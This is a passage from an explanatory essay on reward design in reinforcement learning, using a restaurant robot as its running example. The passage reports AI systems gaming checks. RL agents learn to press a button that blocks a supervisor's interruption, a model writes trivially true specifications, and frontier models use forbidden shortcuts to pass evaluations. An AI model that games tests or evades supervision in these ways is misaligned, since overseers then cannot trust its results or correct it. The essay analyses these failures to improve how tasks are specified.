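However, a maintain clause can repair a loose condition. In another grid world that Bacchiani tested, the original reward favoured pressing a button that stopped a supervisor from interrupting the agent, and 47 of 50 agents learned to press it. When the reward depended on the formula "reach the goal and never press the button", none did. They satisfied the formula half the time, the highest possible rate.

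A penalty on the action that undoes the cleaning must exceed 87.5 points, and this threshold rises with the reward. The penalty does not address loose conditions, prevented triggers or idle success. RoboX can also avoid it by getting somebody else to make the mess, for example by overfilling the glasses. Penalizing every change from clean to dirty removes this loophole, but it also penalizes RoboX for the customers' spills. RoboX then loses an average of 12.5 points per spill and clean-up, which gives it a reason to keep customers away.

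The framework offers another way to separate the two kinds of spill, because it updates the requirement variables once after the robot's action and again after each event. An engineer could let only events activate the requirement. RoboX would then earn nothing for cleaning up its own spills, but it could still earn rewards by overfilling glasses.

*Vacuity checks* detect prevented triggers, as well as idle success when an idle run satisfies the formula vacuously. They can miss loose conditions, and they can mislead when the agent manufactures triggers. In the toy example, the formula is "whenever *x* is false, *x* is eventually true". An agent that leaves *x* true satisfies this vacuously, while one that keeps undoing and redoing *x* exercises the whole formula. An engineer who preferred the less vacuous policy would therefore choose the one that keeps undoing *x*.

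Another check, weakening part of the formula and retraining the agent to see whether its behaviour changes, can be uninformative, as Bacchiani proves. If the reward is for satisfying the formula, any policy that is certain to satisfy the stronger version is optimal under both, so a difference between the trained agents may be accidental. Bacchiani examined 4,526 parts of formulas in 173 published specifications, and only 631 passed a basic screen for whether such a test would be valid.

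### Verifying the reward before training

An engineer can apply a remedy only after noticing the fault. Mallozzi and colleagues therefore proposed checking the reward function before training starts. Their method, MoVEMo, works as follows:

1. The engineer models each goal as a state machine and attaches a reward to every state, such as "centre of the road" or "off the road".
2. The engineer writes down properties that the rewards should have. UPPAAL, a model checker, searches all possible states of the machines and produces a counterexample if a property fails.
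3. A set of translation rules turns the machines into a monitor, which runs alongside the agent and gives it the rewards.
4. The monitor also records which states the agent visits.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated racing car, with six machines and 21 states. One property they checked was that the reward for speed is negative when the car is more than 10 km/h from its target speed. Another was that the total reward is positive when the car is undamaged, in the centre of the road and close to its target speed. The checks helped them find and correct mistakes in their rewards.

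They then compared the result with an existing reward that favoured forward speed and penalized sideways movement and distance from the centre. The table shows averages over 100 training runs, each lasting until the car completed 20 laps.

| | Alone: existing | Alone: MoVEMo | With opponents: existing | With opponents: MoVEMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes | 303 | 146 | 1,313 | 926 |
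| Time in centre | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Time stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

Agents learned faster with the new reward, although they got stuck more often when there were opponents. The new reward also had terms for curves, damage and getting stuck that the existing one lacked, so the comparison does not show how much the verification contributed.

The two properties, as printed, are also flawed. The first formula covers only cars that are too slow, so it would hold even if a car at 150 km/h earned a positive reward for its speed. The second applies only when the "speed error" is below 10 and the car is more than 10 km/h below its target. If "speed error" means the gap between the car's speed and its target, no car can meet both conditions, and the property is vacuously true of every reward function.

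Software could have caught this. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) cites a proof that every satisfaction of a formula is vacuous if and only if the formula is equivalent to some mutated version of itself. Here, replacing "the total reward is positive" with "false" produces an equivalent formula.

Even correct properties of this kind cannot reveal a loop, because each concerns the reward in a single state. In the toy model, an engineer could verify that achieving *x* always earns a positive reward and that undoing it always earns a negative one, but the best policy would still be to alternate between the two forever.

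*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) checks accumulated rewards together with a model of the car's movement. A reward automaton keeps separate totals for safety, progress and comfort. While the car is too close to an obstacle, the safety total falls and the other two stay the same. One query tests whether the weighted sum of the three totals can be positive at such a moment. With queries like this, Gu found that some weights were wrong, because accumulated rewards for progress could exceed the punishment for unsafe driving. Each query took less than 20 seconds, but these times are for only one scenario, a left turn at an intersection.

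This query is stricter than its stated purpose requires, which is to prevent other rewards from making up for unsafe behaviour. A car that has driven safely for a minute fails the test as soon as it gets too close to something, because its total reward is still positive. A better query would check what the car earns while it is too close. A similar query could detect the toy example's loop by testing whether the agent can leave a state where *x* is true and return to it with more points. In the full restaurant, intended behaviour such as serving one party after another would also trigger this query, so someone would have to review the results.

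Engineers can verify the trained policy instead of the reward. In the methods covered by *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), a solver takes a policy and a safety property and returns a counterexample, a guarantee about reachable states, or a list of unsafe regions. Verification can catch bad behaviour whatever its cause, but only if someone thought to write a property that forbids it.

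### Flaws that only stronger agents exploit

A flaw in a reward may do no harm until an agent is capable enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards for the video game Riverraid and for simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose. They trained agents of different sizes on the flawed rewards, then scored the agents on the intended ones. For five of the nine, the score on the intended reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of these the fall was sudden.

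In one traffic task, the intended goal was short journeys, but agents were rewarded for a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars a little, but agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. This let the many cars already on the highway keep their speed, so the average rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck. In Riverraid, agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some of them did this by using a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

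Greater capability was not always harmful. In Riverraid, larger agents generally flew better and also scored more points on the intended measure. All these networks were tiny by current standards, so the sizes at which behaviour changed are now of historical interest, but a reward that works with a weak agent may still fail with a stronger one.

### Outcome checks for language-model agents

Language-model agents use tools to do jobs such as repairing software or changing flight bookings. Developers usually score them by checking the final outcome, and also use these checks as rewards in training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), these rewards avoid the errors of a learned reward model and can fail only when an incorrect solution passes the check.

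"The tests pass" is an achieve requirement with no maintain clause, so it does not require the agent to leave the tests alone or to keep the rest of the program working. The check can also be trivial to satisfy. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model learned to write formal specifications for existing code and earned a reward if a verifier confirmed that the code met them. The model wrote specifications so weak that they were trivially true. To prevent this, the researchers added a reward based on the logical subset relation between specifications.

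*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks and found flawed outcome checks in seven. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, some patches passed the tests without solving the problem. As a result, 24% of the top 50 positions on the leaderboard were wrong.

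An agent can succeed on some tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench by doing nothing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the correct final state. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for these the correct final state is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that gave only empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

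Their checklist includes checking the irrelevant parts of the final state as well as the relevant ones. This acts as a maintain clause and would catch an agent that changes the right booking but deletes another. It does not help with the impossible tasks, because an idle agent leaves everything as it was. Those tasks also need an achieve requirement, such as that the agent tells the customer why it cannot change the ticket. The same applies to RoboX and the sold-out dish. Running a do-nothing agent on every task is an easy way to find such cases.

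More recent agents also break rules to pass. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tasks, a model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by a permitted route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested used shortcuts or forbidden actions, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Having the flag is a loose condition because it is true however the model got it. The US standards institute NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the real setting.

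Counts of such cheating may be too low. NIST used a transcript-review tool to search records of earlier tests and had people confirm each case the tool reported, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed others. Even an accurate low count would show only that an agent rarely exploits the flaw, and another agent trained on the same check could still exploit it.

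## Action costs, bonuses and weights

A reward function can produce unwanted behavior even if it has no loophole. The 90 points that RoboX earns for reaching the kitchen are a reward of 100 minus a movement cost of 10. The engineer chooses these two numbers separately, but the optimal policy depends on their relative size.

Elrakaiby and colleagues make action costs optional, with a default of zero, and doing nothing always has a cost of zero. RoboX will therefore try to meet a requirement only if trying raises its expected return.

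### When a cost stops the agent from trying

Suppose each attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and earns *r* on success, while a failed attempt leaves the robot where it was. The value V of persisting satisfies V = *pr* − *c* + γ(1 − *p*)V, so

V = (*pr* − *c*) / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

The denominator is positive, so persisting is worthwhile only if *pr* is greater than *c*. With a reward of 100 and a cost of 10, RoboX gives up if its chance of success is below 10%. The discount factor does not affect this threshold, because every attempt has the same chance of success, reward and cost. A robot that knows *p* will therefore keep trying however often it fails. A learning agent has to estimate *p*, and a few early failures can push its estimate below 10% even if *p* is higher. If it then stops trying, it gets no new data to correct the estimate.

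Discounting matters when the agent has to pay for several steps before it earns anything. If an errand takes *n* steps and earns its reward on the last one, its value is

γⁿ⁻¹*r* − *c*(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

The table uses a reward of 100, a cost of 10 per step and γ = 0.9.

| Steps | Discounted reward | Discounted costs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.0 | 46.9 | 12.2 |
| 7 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 47.8 | 57.0 | −9.1 |

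RoboX will go on a seven-step errand but not on an eight-step one. Without discounting, it would go up to nine steps and be indifferent at ten. The owner's requirement sets no distance limit, but RoboX will not serve a table eight steps away unless something else brings it closer. An engineer who tests only the closer tables will not notice this. Raising the reward to 120 gets RoboX to go on the eight-step errand, but it will still not go on errands beyond some greater distance.

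Sometimes the owner wants costs only to break ties, so that RoboX takes the shorter of two equally reliable routes. The total cost of an evening must then be smaller than the reward multiplied by the smallest difference in success rates that the owner cares about. If that difference is one percentage point, a request is worth 100 points and RoboX makes at most 200 moves, each move should cost less than 0.005 points, and a cost of 10 is 2,000 times that limit.

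### Step costs that reward early failure

An action cost applies only when the agent does something. A step cost applies on every step until the run ends, and engineers often use one to make an agent hurry. This works if reaching the goal is the only way to end the run. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of an agent on a grid that loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. Without discounting, its return is minus the number of steps, so the optimal policy reaches the goal in the fewest steps on average.

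The same step cost can make failing the better choice if failure also ends the run. Suppose reaching a goal 20 steps away earns 5 points, crashing loses 10 and each step loses 1. Reaching the goal gives 5 − 20 = −15, while crashing on the first step gives −10 − 1 = −11, so the optimal policy is to crash at once. Heading for the goal is better only if the goal is fewer than 16 steps away.

Without the step cost, the totals would be 5 and −10, in the right order. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers a run's total by the run's length, which favours short runs, however they end. Knox points out that this shift, like the one between maintain rewards and penalties, is safe if all runs have the same length, which they usually don't in tasks with goal or failure states. If the constant is positive, the agent may instead put off reaching the goal to keep collecting it.

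In the example, a crash penalty above 14 would be enough, but a goal further away would need a larger one. Penalizing the agent for the unused steps when it crashes is more robust. With a limit of 100 steps, the agent would then lose 110 points for an immediate crash. Similarly, in the restaurant, if RoboX loses a point for each step that table 1 waits, and the penalty stops when the customers give up and leave, RoboX may do best by making them leave early.

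### Costs the owner really pays

Some costs are themselves requirements. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) distinguish outcomes that people care about, such as fuel use, from hints about how to behave, such as staying in the centre of the lane. Spending less on fuel can make the result better overall even if the trip is slightly longer, but an agent that learns to follow a hint very well may do worse at everything the hint was meant to help with.

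To find out which kind of cost RoboX has, the engineer can ask what the restaurant loses when the robot moves. If moving uses electricity, causes wear and blocks aisles, the owner can put a price on these losses. For example, if a move costs 2 cents and a served order brings in 10 euros, the ratio is 1 to 500 instead of 1 to 10, and RoboX should keep trying until its chance of success is below 0.2%. If the restaurant loses nothing and the complaint is that the robot looks silly when it wanders about, the engineer could instead penalize movement when no table needs anything.

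The engineer also has to avoid penalizing the same loss twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car with separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs, both of which count damage to the car. RoboX's reward would count battery use twice if the movement cost included it and a maintain requirement already rewarded the robot for staying charged.

### Weights as exchange rates

The weights determined how many steps in the dining room RoboX would give up to deliver food. With 100 points for a delivery and 5 for each step in the dining room, it would give up 19 steps for a delivery but not 21.

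The value of a per-step reward relative to a one-time reward can change with the length of the time step, even if the weights stay the same. At 5 points per step, an hour in the dining room is worth 300 points if steps last a minute and 18,000 if they last a second, while a delivery is worth 100 in both cases. An engineer who shortens the time step therefore has to rescale the maintain reward.

A weighted sum, like GO4RES's average of subgoals, also assumes that partial results can be added together. Knox and colleagues consider a car that earns reward in proportion to the share of its route it covers. A car that always stops halfway earns the same total as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The researchers would prefer the second car for their own commutes, and a restaurant owner would surely rather have half of the dishes delivered than all of them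 left halfway to the table.

Weights also imply an acceptable level of risk. In an example from Knox's lecture, a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. These numbers rank the three outcomes correctly, but driving with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, which is still better than staying parked. The two options are equal only when one trip in six ends in a crash. To move that break-even point to one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty would have to be 99,990. If the training software clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, even a penalty that large can fail, because a crash then counts no more than a successful drive.

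Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which removes the need for arbitrary weights. This is easier for some outcomes than for others. In 2020, for instance, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a statistical death at $11.6 million, but a passenger's fear when a car brakes late has no obvious price.

### The rates in published driving rewards

In their 2021 review, Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. The rewards are now of historical interest, but they show how easily experts can set exchange rates that they would never accept if someone stated them. Three examples from the review's appendix:

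- The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gave 1 point per metre of progress and took away at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. The worst possible damage therefore cost as much as 0.02 millimetres of progress.
- A 2019 reward by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka took away 10 points for a collision, which a car could make up in about 0.2 seconds at 5 metres per second.
- In a 2018 reward by Isele and others for crossing an intersection, a collision cost 10 points and a successful crossing earned 1. A car that waited until the 20-second limit lost 1 point in step costs. Ignoring the step costs while driving, crossing ranked above waiting as long as it succeeded more than about 82% of the time.

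These rates leave out the future rewards that a car loses when a collision ends the run. The review therefore compared two whole drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine ranked the drive with the crash higher.

For the other two, the researchers calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked had the same expected return, and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Even under the stricter reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 before staying parked became the better choice. The human figures are rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but neither point explains such a large gap.

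One argument for a smaller penalty is that, under a realistic one, a car that still crashes often would correctly learn to stay parked and would never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a better policy, or use a small penalty at first and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The final reward then still describes what people want.

The comparison of drives is one of eight checks in the review. Other checks test whether the reward leaves out an outcome that matters, and whether a trained agent's bad habit earns more reward than the same run without it. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, but objected that looking for unintended incentives by hand is impractical in a task as complex as driving. It proposed generating critical scenarios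 automatically as a first step towards a replacement.

### Tuning rewards by trial and error

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it, adjusted the numbers and repeated. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works when the right answer is known. They gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, nearly all students at research universities, an hour each to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty.

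Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and can eat only if it is not thirsty. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table compares the true score with one participant's choice.

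| State | True score | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Under the participant's rewards, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look like a sensible ranking of the four states. Drinking earns 0.3 on every step, and the trip to the food risks the worst state. Overall, 83% of participants judged states one by one, as this participant did, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

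Booth and colleagues counted a reward as valid if its optimal policy achieved the best possible true score for every placement of food and water. By this test, 53% of participants submitted an invalid reward. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners. The true score would have worked as a reward with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added something to it.

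Tuning also fitted rewards to particular algorithms. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least for the easiest placement, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than the submitted one when used with one of three standard algorithms. One of the 15 tried a reward that scored about 138,000 over training with the DDQN algorithm, then submitted one that scored about 1,000 with it.

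In a separate experiment, the researchers trained ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, partly because the discount factor can change which policy is optimal. Changing the learning rate cannot do this, yet it gave a correlation of only 0.11. The study covers a single toy task, but this makes the number of invalid rewards more worrying, since a real task offers many more ways to get a reward wrong.

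Booth and colleagues do not rule out revising a reward. Knox and colleagues consider revision reasonable if watching an agent changes the designer's idea of the task. They also accept choosing bonuses by trial and error, as long as the bonuses only help the agent learn and the designer keeps them separate from the true reward.

### Bonuses for progress

Designers add such bonuses, called shaping, because an agent that earns nothing until it reaches table 1 may wander for a long time before it learns anything. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When the agent received a bonus for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, it learned to ride in circles. If the agent earns 1 point per metre of progress towards the goal, riding in a circle 10 metres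 across earns 10 points a lap, with no limit on the number of laps.

Charging the agent for riding away would cancel the gain. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer chooses a potential Φ(*s*), a number for each state that says how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* is then

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

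Adding this bonus to the reward does not change which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along a run through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ:

(γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

Each intermediate potential appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. In an infinite run with discounting, the last term shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded. The return of every policy that starts in *s*₀ then changes by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

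Suppose RoboX is three steps from table 1, γ is 0.9 and the potential is minus the distance. If it goes straight there, its bonuses are 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which come to 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3 after discounting. If it takes a step forward, a step back and then goes to the table, its bonuses are 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which also come to 3 after discounting, so the detour earns no extra bonus.

The theorem has conditions that are easy to miss:

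- The potential may depend only on the state. If it depends on earlier events, the state has to record them, as it does when the bonus uses the state of a reward machine.
- The discount factor in the bonus must be the one in the agent's return.
- If runs can end, every final state needs the same potential, normally zero. This includes failures, so RoboX must collect its full 3 points even if it drops the dish on the way.

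Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that a bonus of any other form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A later paper, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), characterises all changes to a reward that preserve optimal policies.

Few driving researchers used this result. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. They studied eight of those 13 in detail, and none discussed whether the shaping was safe. In one, a racing car received less reward the further it was from the centre of the track, and its developers reported that it stayed in the centre instead of taking the best line through the bends.

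The CARLA reward shows a different misuse. It penalizes changes in how much of the car is on the pavement, so a car loses 2 points when it drives onto the pavement and gets them back when it leaves. Without discounting, this is a potential-based bonus, and the car can drive along the pavement for a kilometre with no net penalty as long as it returns to the road. Because its rewards and penalties cancel out, a potential is suitable for giving hints but not for enforcing requirements.

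Safe bonuses do not guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several common algorithms these bonuses have the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess, which the agent must unlearn if it is bad. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary bonuses but were much less sensitive to scale.

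### Limits and priorities instead of weights

An engineer who cannot justify an exchange rate can give the agent a different kind of instruction, but each alternative requires knowing something else.

| Method | What the engineer must supply |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | An exchange rate between every two requirements |
| Constraints | A limit for each requirement except the one to maximise |
| Strict priorities | An order of importance |
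| Hierarchical shaping | A class for each requirement and a score for how nearly a state meets it |

With constraints, the owner might ask for as many deliveries as possible, provided that RoboX spills something on at most 1% of evenings. A common way to solve such a problem is to let the algorithm adjust how heavily spills count relative to deliveries. It raises the penalty for spills while the policy spills too often and lowers it when the policy is within the limit.

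The solution may require choosing between policies at random. Suppose a fast policy earns 100 points and spills on 3% of evenings, while a careful one earns 80 and never spills. If spills are allowed on at most 1% of evenings, the best choice is to use the fast policy on a randomly chosen third of evenings, for an average of 86.7 points. No fixed penalty makes this mixture the only best choice, for the same reason that no penalty could express a small tolerance for failure. The owner may also set a limit that no policy can meet, so someone has to know roughly what is achievable.

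Constraints suit temporal requirements because they can limit the probability of breaking a formula, as in the 2026 method of Mestres and colleagues for "always" requirements. Berducci and Grosu, in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), treat safety requirements as constraints and use shaping only for the goal and for comfort.

A strict priority order needs no numbers. The agent first makes spills as unlikely as possible, then chooses the policy with the most deliveries among those that are equally safe. But when outcomes are random, two policies are rarely equally safe. If each trip carries a tiny risk of a spill, the safest policy is never to carry anything, so the agent makes no deliveries. The engineer can allow a small tolerance, but this means setting a limit again.

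With finitely many policies, a large enough weight on safety has the same effect as giving safety strict priority. The weight needed depends on the smallest difference in risk between policies. Some multi-objective tasks have no equivalent Markovian reward. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares what a range of alternatives can express.

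### Hierarchical shaping

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, build priorities into a shaping potential. Their language has three classes of requirement:

- *safety*: a condition that must always hold, such as not hitting a wall;
- *target*: a single goal, such as completing a lap;
- *comfort*: conditions that should hold as often as possible, such as smooth steering.

Each requirement gets a score in every state. Safety scores are 0 or 1, and the others range from 0 to 1 according to how close the state is to meeting the condition. The potential multiplies each score by the scores of all the more important requirements and adds up the results. With one safety requirement, it is

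Φ = safety + safety × target + safety × target × (sum of comfort scores).

For a safe car that is halfway round the track with comfort scores of 0.8 and 0.4, this gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.1. If the car hits a wall, all the terms are 0, whereas an equally weighted sum would still give 1.7. Comfort also counts for more as the car nears its goal.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated tasks. On every task, its success rate was within 5% of the rate for the best reward they tried, including rewards that experts had written by hand. An earlier version of the work, *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021), gives figures for five of the tasks. The table shows how often the trained agents reached the target without breaking a safety requirement.

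| Task | Hand-written | Robustness score | Equal weights | Safety weighted most | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 74% | 32% | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Following a car | 97% | 12% | 73% | 81% | 99% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 72% | 0% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Walking on two legs | 99% | 45% | 40% | 43% | 96% |
| Walking over obstacles | 29% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 85% |

The hierarchical reward was the only one that did well throughout. The 2021 paper attributes the poor results of the weighted sums to their sensitivity to the choice of weights, but the results from the two sets of weights never differed by more than 8 percentage points. The bigger problem seems to be that a fixed sum keeps rewarding comfort when the agent is making no progress.

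Comfort requirements also changed how the agents behaved. In the lap task, cars trained with them steered and accelerated more smoothly, and stayed below the maximum speed 99% of the time, compared with 36% for cars trained without them. But the cars trained with comfort requirements stayed above the minimum speed 48% of the time, compared with 89% for the others.

These gains are hard to reconcile with the theorem that Berducci and colleagues prove for their method. The basic reward is given only for reaching the target. If the bonuses leave the optimal policies unchanged, comfort cannot affect which policy is best, and the smoother driving must come from the way the agents learn.

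The proof, however, omits the condition on final states. The method adds Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) without discounting, so the bonuses sum to the potential at the end of the run minus the potential at the start. In the lap task, which has five comfort requirements, the potential is 0 after a crash and up to 7 at the finish. Suppose policy A finishes 45% of its laps in perfect comfort and crashes on the rest, while policy B is always halfway round, safe and comfortable, when time runs out. Under the basic reward, A averages 0.45 and B gets 0. With the bonuses, and leaving out the starting potential, which is the same for both, A averages 0.45 × (1 + 7) = 3.6 and B gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4, so B ranks higher.

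Setting the potential to zero in every final state would make the theorem hold, but comfort would then not affect the optimal policy. An owner who wants comfort has to include it in the basic reward or set a limit for it.

Berducci and colleagues report good results with up to seven requirements and describe handling larger numbers of conflicting requirements as an open problem. Their language also has no time limits on individual requirements. To express "be at table 1 within four steps", an engineer would have to add a countdown to the state and then require, as a safety condition, that the countdown never runs out while the customer is waiting.

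## Events the model leaves out

A reward can express exactly what the restaurant owner wants and still lead to a useless policy, because the best action also depends on what other people do. RoboX plans using probabilities of what its customers will do, and an engineer had to decide which events to include and how likely each one is.

### Folding events into actions

An MDP has no separate place for events, only a probability of moving from one state to another under each action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, explain how to build such a model from a description that keeps actions and events apart. The engineer supplies

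- the transition probabilities of each action if no event occurs;
- the transition probabilities of each event if it does occur;
- the probability that each event occurs in each state.

Suppose an event occurs in state *s* with probability *o*(*s*) and then leads to *s′* with probability P*ₑ*(*s*, *s′*). Its overall probability of moving the system from *s* to *s′* is

*o*(*s*) × P*ₑ*(*s*, *s′*), plus 1 − *o*(*s*) if *s′* = *s*,

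because the state stays the same when the event does not occur. A program then multiplies the action's matrix of probabilities by the matrix of each event in turn. Boutilier and colleagues print these factors in the reverse order. An engineer who copies their formula and stores current states in rows, as they do, will apply the events before the action. The appendix to *Optimal by Design* has the action first.

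The toy model of Elrakaiby and colleagues, in which *x* could mean "table 1 is clean", shows the result. RoboX's cleaning action succeeds with probability 0.8. While the table is dirty, there is also an event that occurs with probability 0.2 and cleans it in 80% of cases, as if a waiter sometimes did the job. The probability that a dirty table is clean at the end of the step is then

- 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if RoboX does nothing;
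- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.832 if RoboX cleans.

Folding lets an engineer reward outcomes that only other people can bring about, as in `achieve table1=paid`. A classical planner accepts only goals the robot can reach by its own actions. In the restaurant model, one such requirement replaced four separate planning goals.

### What happens within a step

When Elrakaiby and colleagues fold events, they assume that the action takes effect before any event and that the order of the events doesn't matter.

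Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that tries to pick up mail in the same step as the mail arrives. If the mail comes first, the robot gets it, and otherwise the mail stays in the box. Suppose mail arrives in 20% of steps and is equally likely to come before or after the pickup. An attempt in a step that starts with an empty box then succeeds 10% of the time, but a model that always puts the pickup first gives it zero probability of success. Under such a model, RoboX would similarly gain nothing by reaching for a dish that is nearly ready.

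Sometimes simultaneous actions cannot be modeled correctly as a sequence, whichever order is chosen. If a robot or a person lifts one side of a table alone, the glass on it spills. If they lift opposite sides at the same time, nothing spills, so the result is not a combination of the two separate effects.

In the original paper, the assumption about the order of events requires that two events lead to the same outcome in either order and that neither changes the other's probability of occurring. Elrakaiby and colleagues mention only the first requirement and write that their restaurant meets the assumption, but an empty table violates it. Suppose customers arrive with probability 0.5 and, once seated, ask to order with probability 0.2. If the program applies the arrival first, the table ends the step at "requested" with probability 0.1 and at "occupied" with probability 0.4. If it applies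 the request first, nobody is there to make one, so the table ends at "occupied" with probability 0.5 and never at "requested".

An engineer can find such cases by multiplying each pair of event matrices in both orders. With four events at each of four tables, there are 120 pairs to check. One repair is to test the conditions of all events on the state right after the action, so that new customers cannot order until the next step.

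Boutilier and colleagues also treat events as independent, for simplicity. Under this assumption, if four tables each ask to order with probability 0.2, all four do so in the same step only 0.16% of the time. If the tables tend to order together, for example when a football match ends on the restaurant's television, the true figure could be close to 20%. Describing such dependence in full requires a probability for every subset of events.

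### Waiting for a second order

In Elrakaiby and colleagues' example of good planning, RoboX has taken one order and delays its trip to the kitchen because another table is likely to order soon. The numbers below are invented to show how this delay can go wrong.

RoboX earns 100 points if it leaves with one order and 200 if a second order arrives first. Leaving ends the episode, and waiting costs nothing. If the second table orders with probability *q* on each step, the value W of waiting satisfies

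W = γ(200*q* + (1 − *q*)W), which gives W = 200γ*q* / (1 − γ(1 − *q*)).

With γ = 0.95 and *q* = 0.2, waiting is worth about 158 points, so the optimal policy is to wait. Suppose the second table has closed for the night, but the model has no event for this. No order comes, so the state never changes and the policy gives the same action every time. RoboX waits forever, earns nothing, and never brings the first table its food.

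Waiting is better than leaving when W is above 100, which simplifies to

*q* > (1 − γ) / γ.

The threshold is about 0.053 at γ = 0.95 and 0.010 at γ = 0.99, so a robot that discounts the future less will wait for rarer events. An error in *q* matters only if it puts the estimate and the true value on opposite sides of the threshold. At γ = 0.95, an estimate of 0.2 does no harm if the true probability is 0.06, because waiting is still worth 107 points. If the true probability is 0.02, waiting is worth only 55, and RoboX loses 45 points by staying. A model that leaves out the second order would make RoboX leave at once and earn 100 instead of 158.

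### Four ways to get events wrong

| Failure | In the waiting example |
|---|---|
| Missing event | The second table can close, but the model has no event for it |
| Wrong probability | The table orders on 2% of steps and the model has 20%, either from the start or because customers' habits have changed |
| Detection error | RoboX misses the second order and keeps waiting, or registers an order that nobody placed and leaves too early |
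| Unaided reward | A waiter takes the second order to the kitchen, and RoboX still earns 200 |

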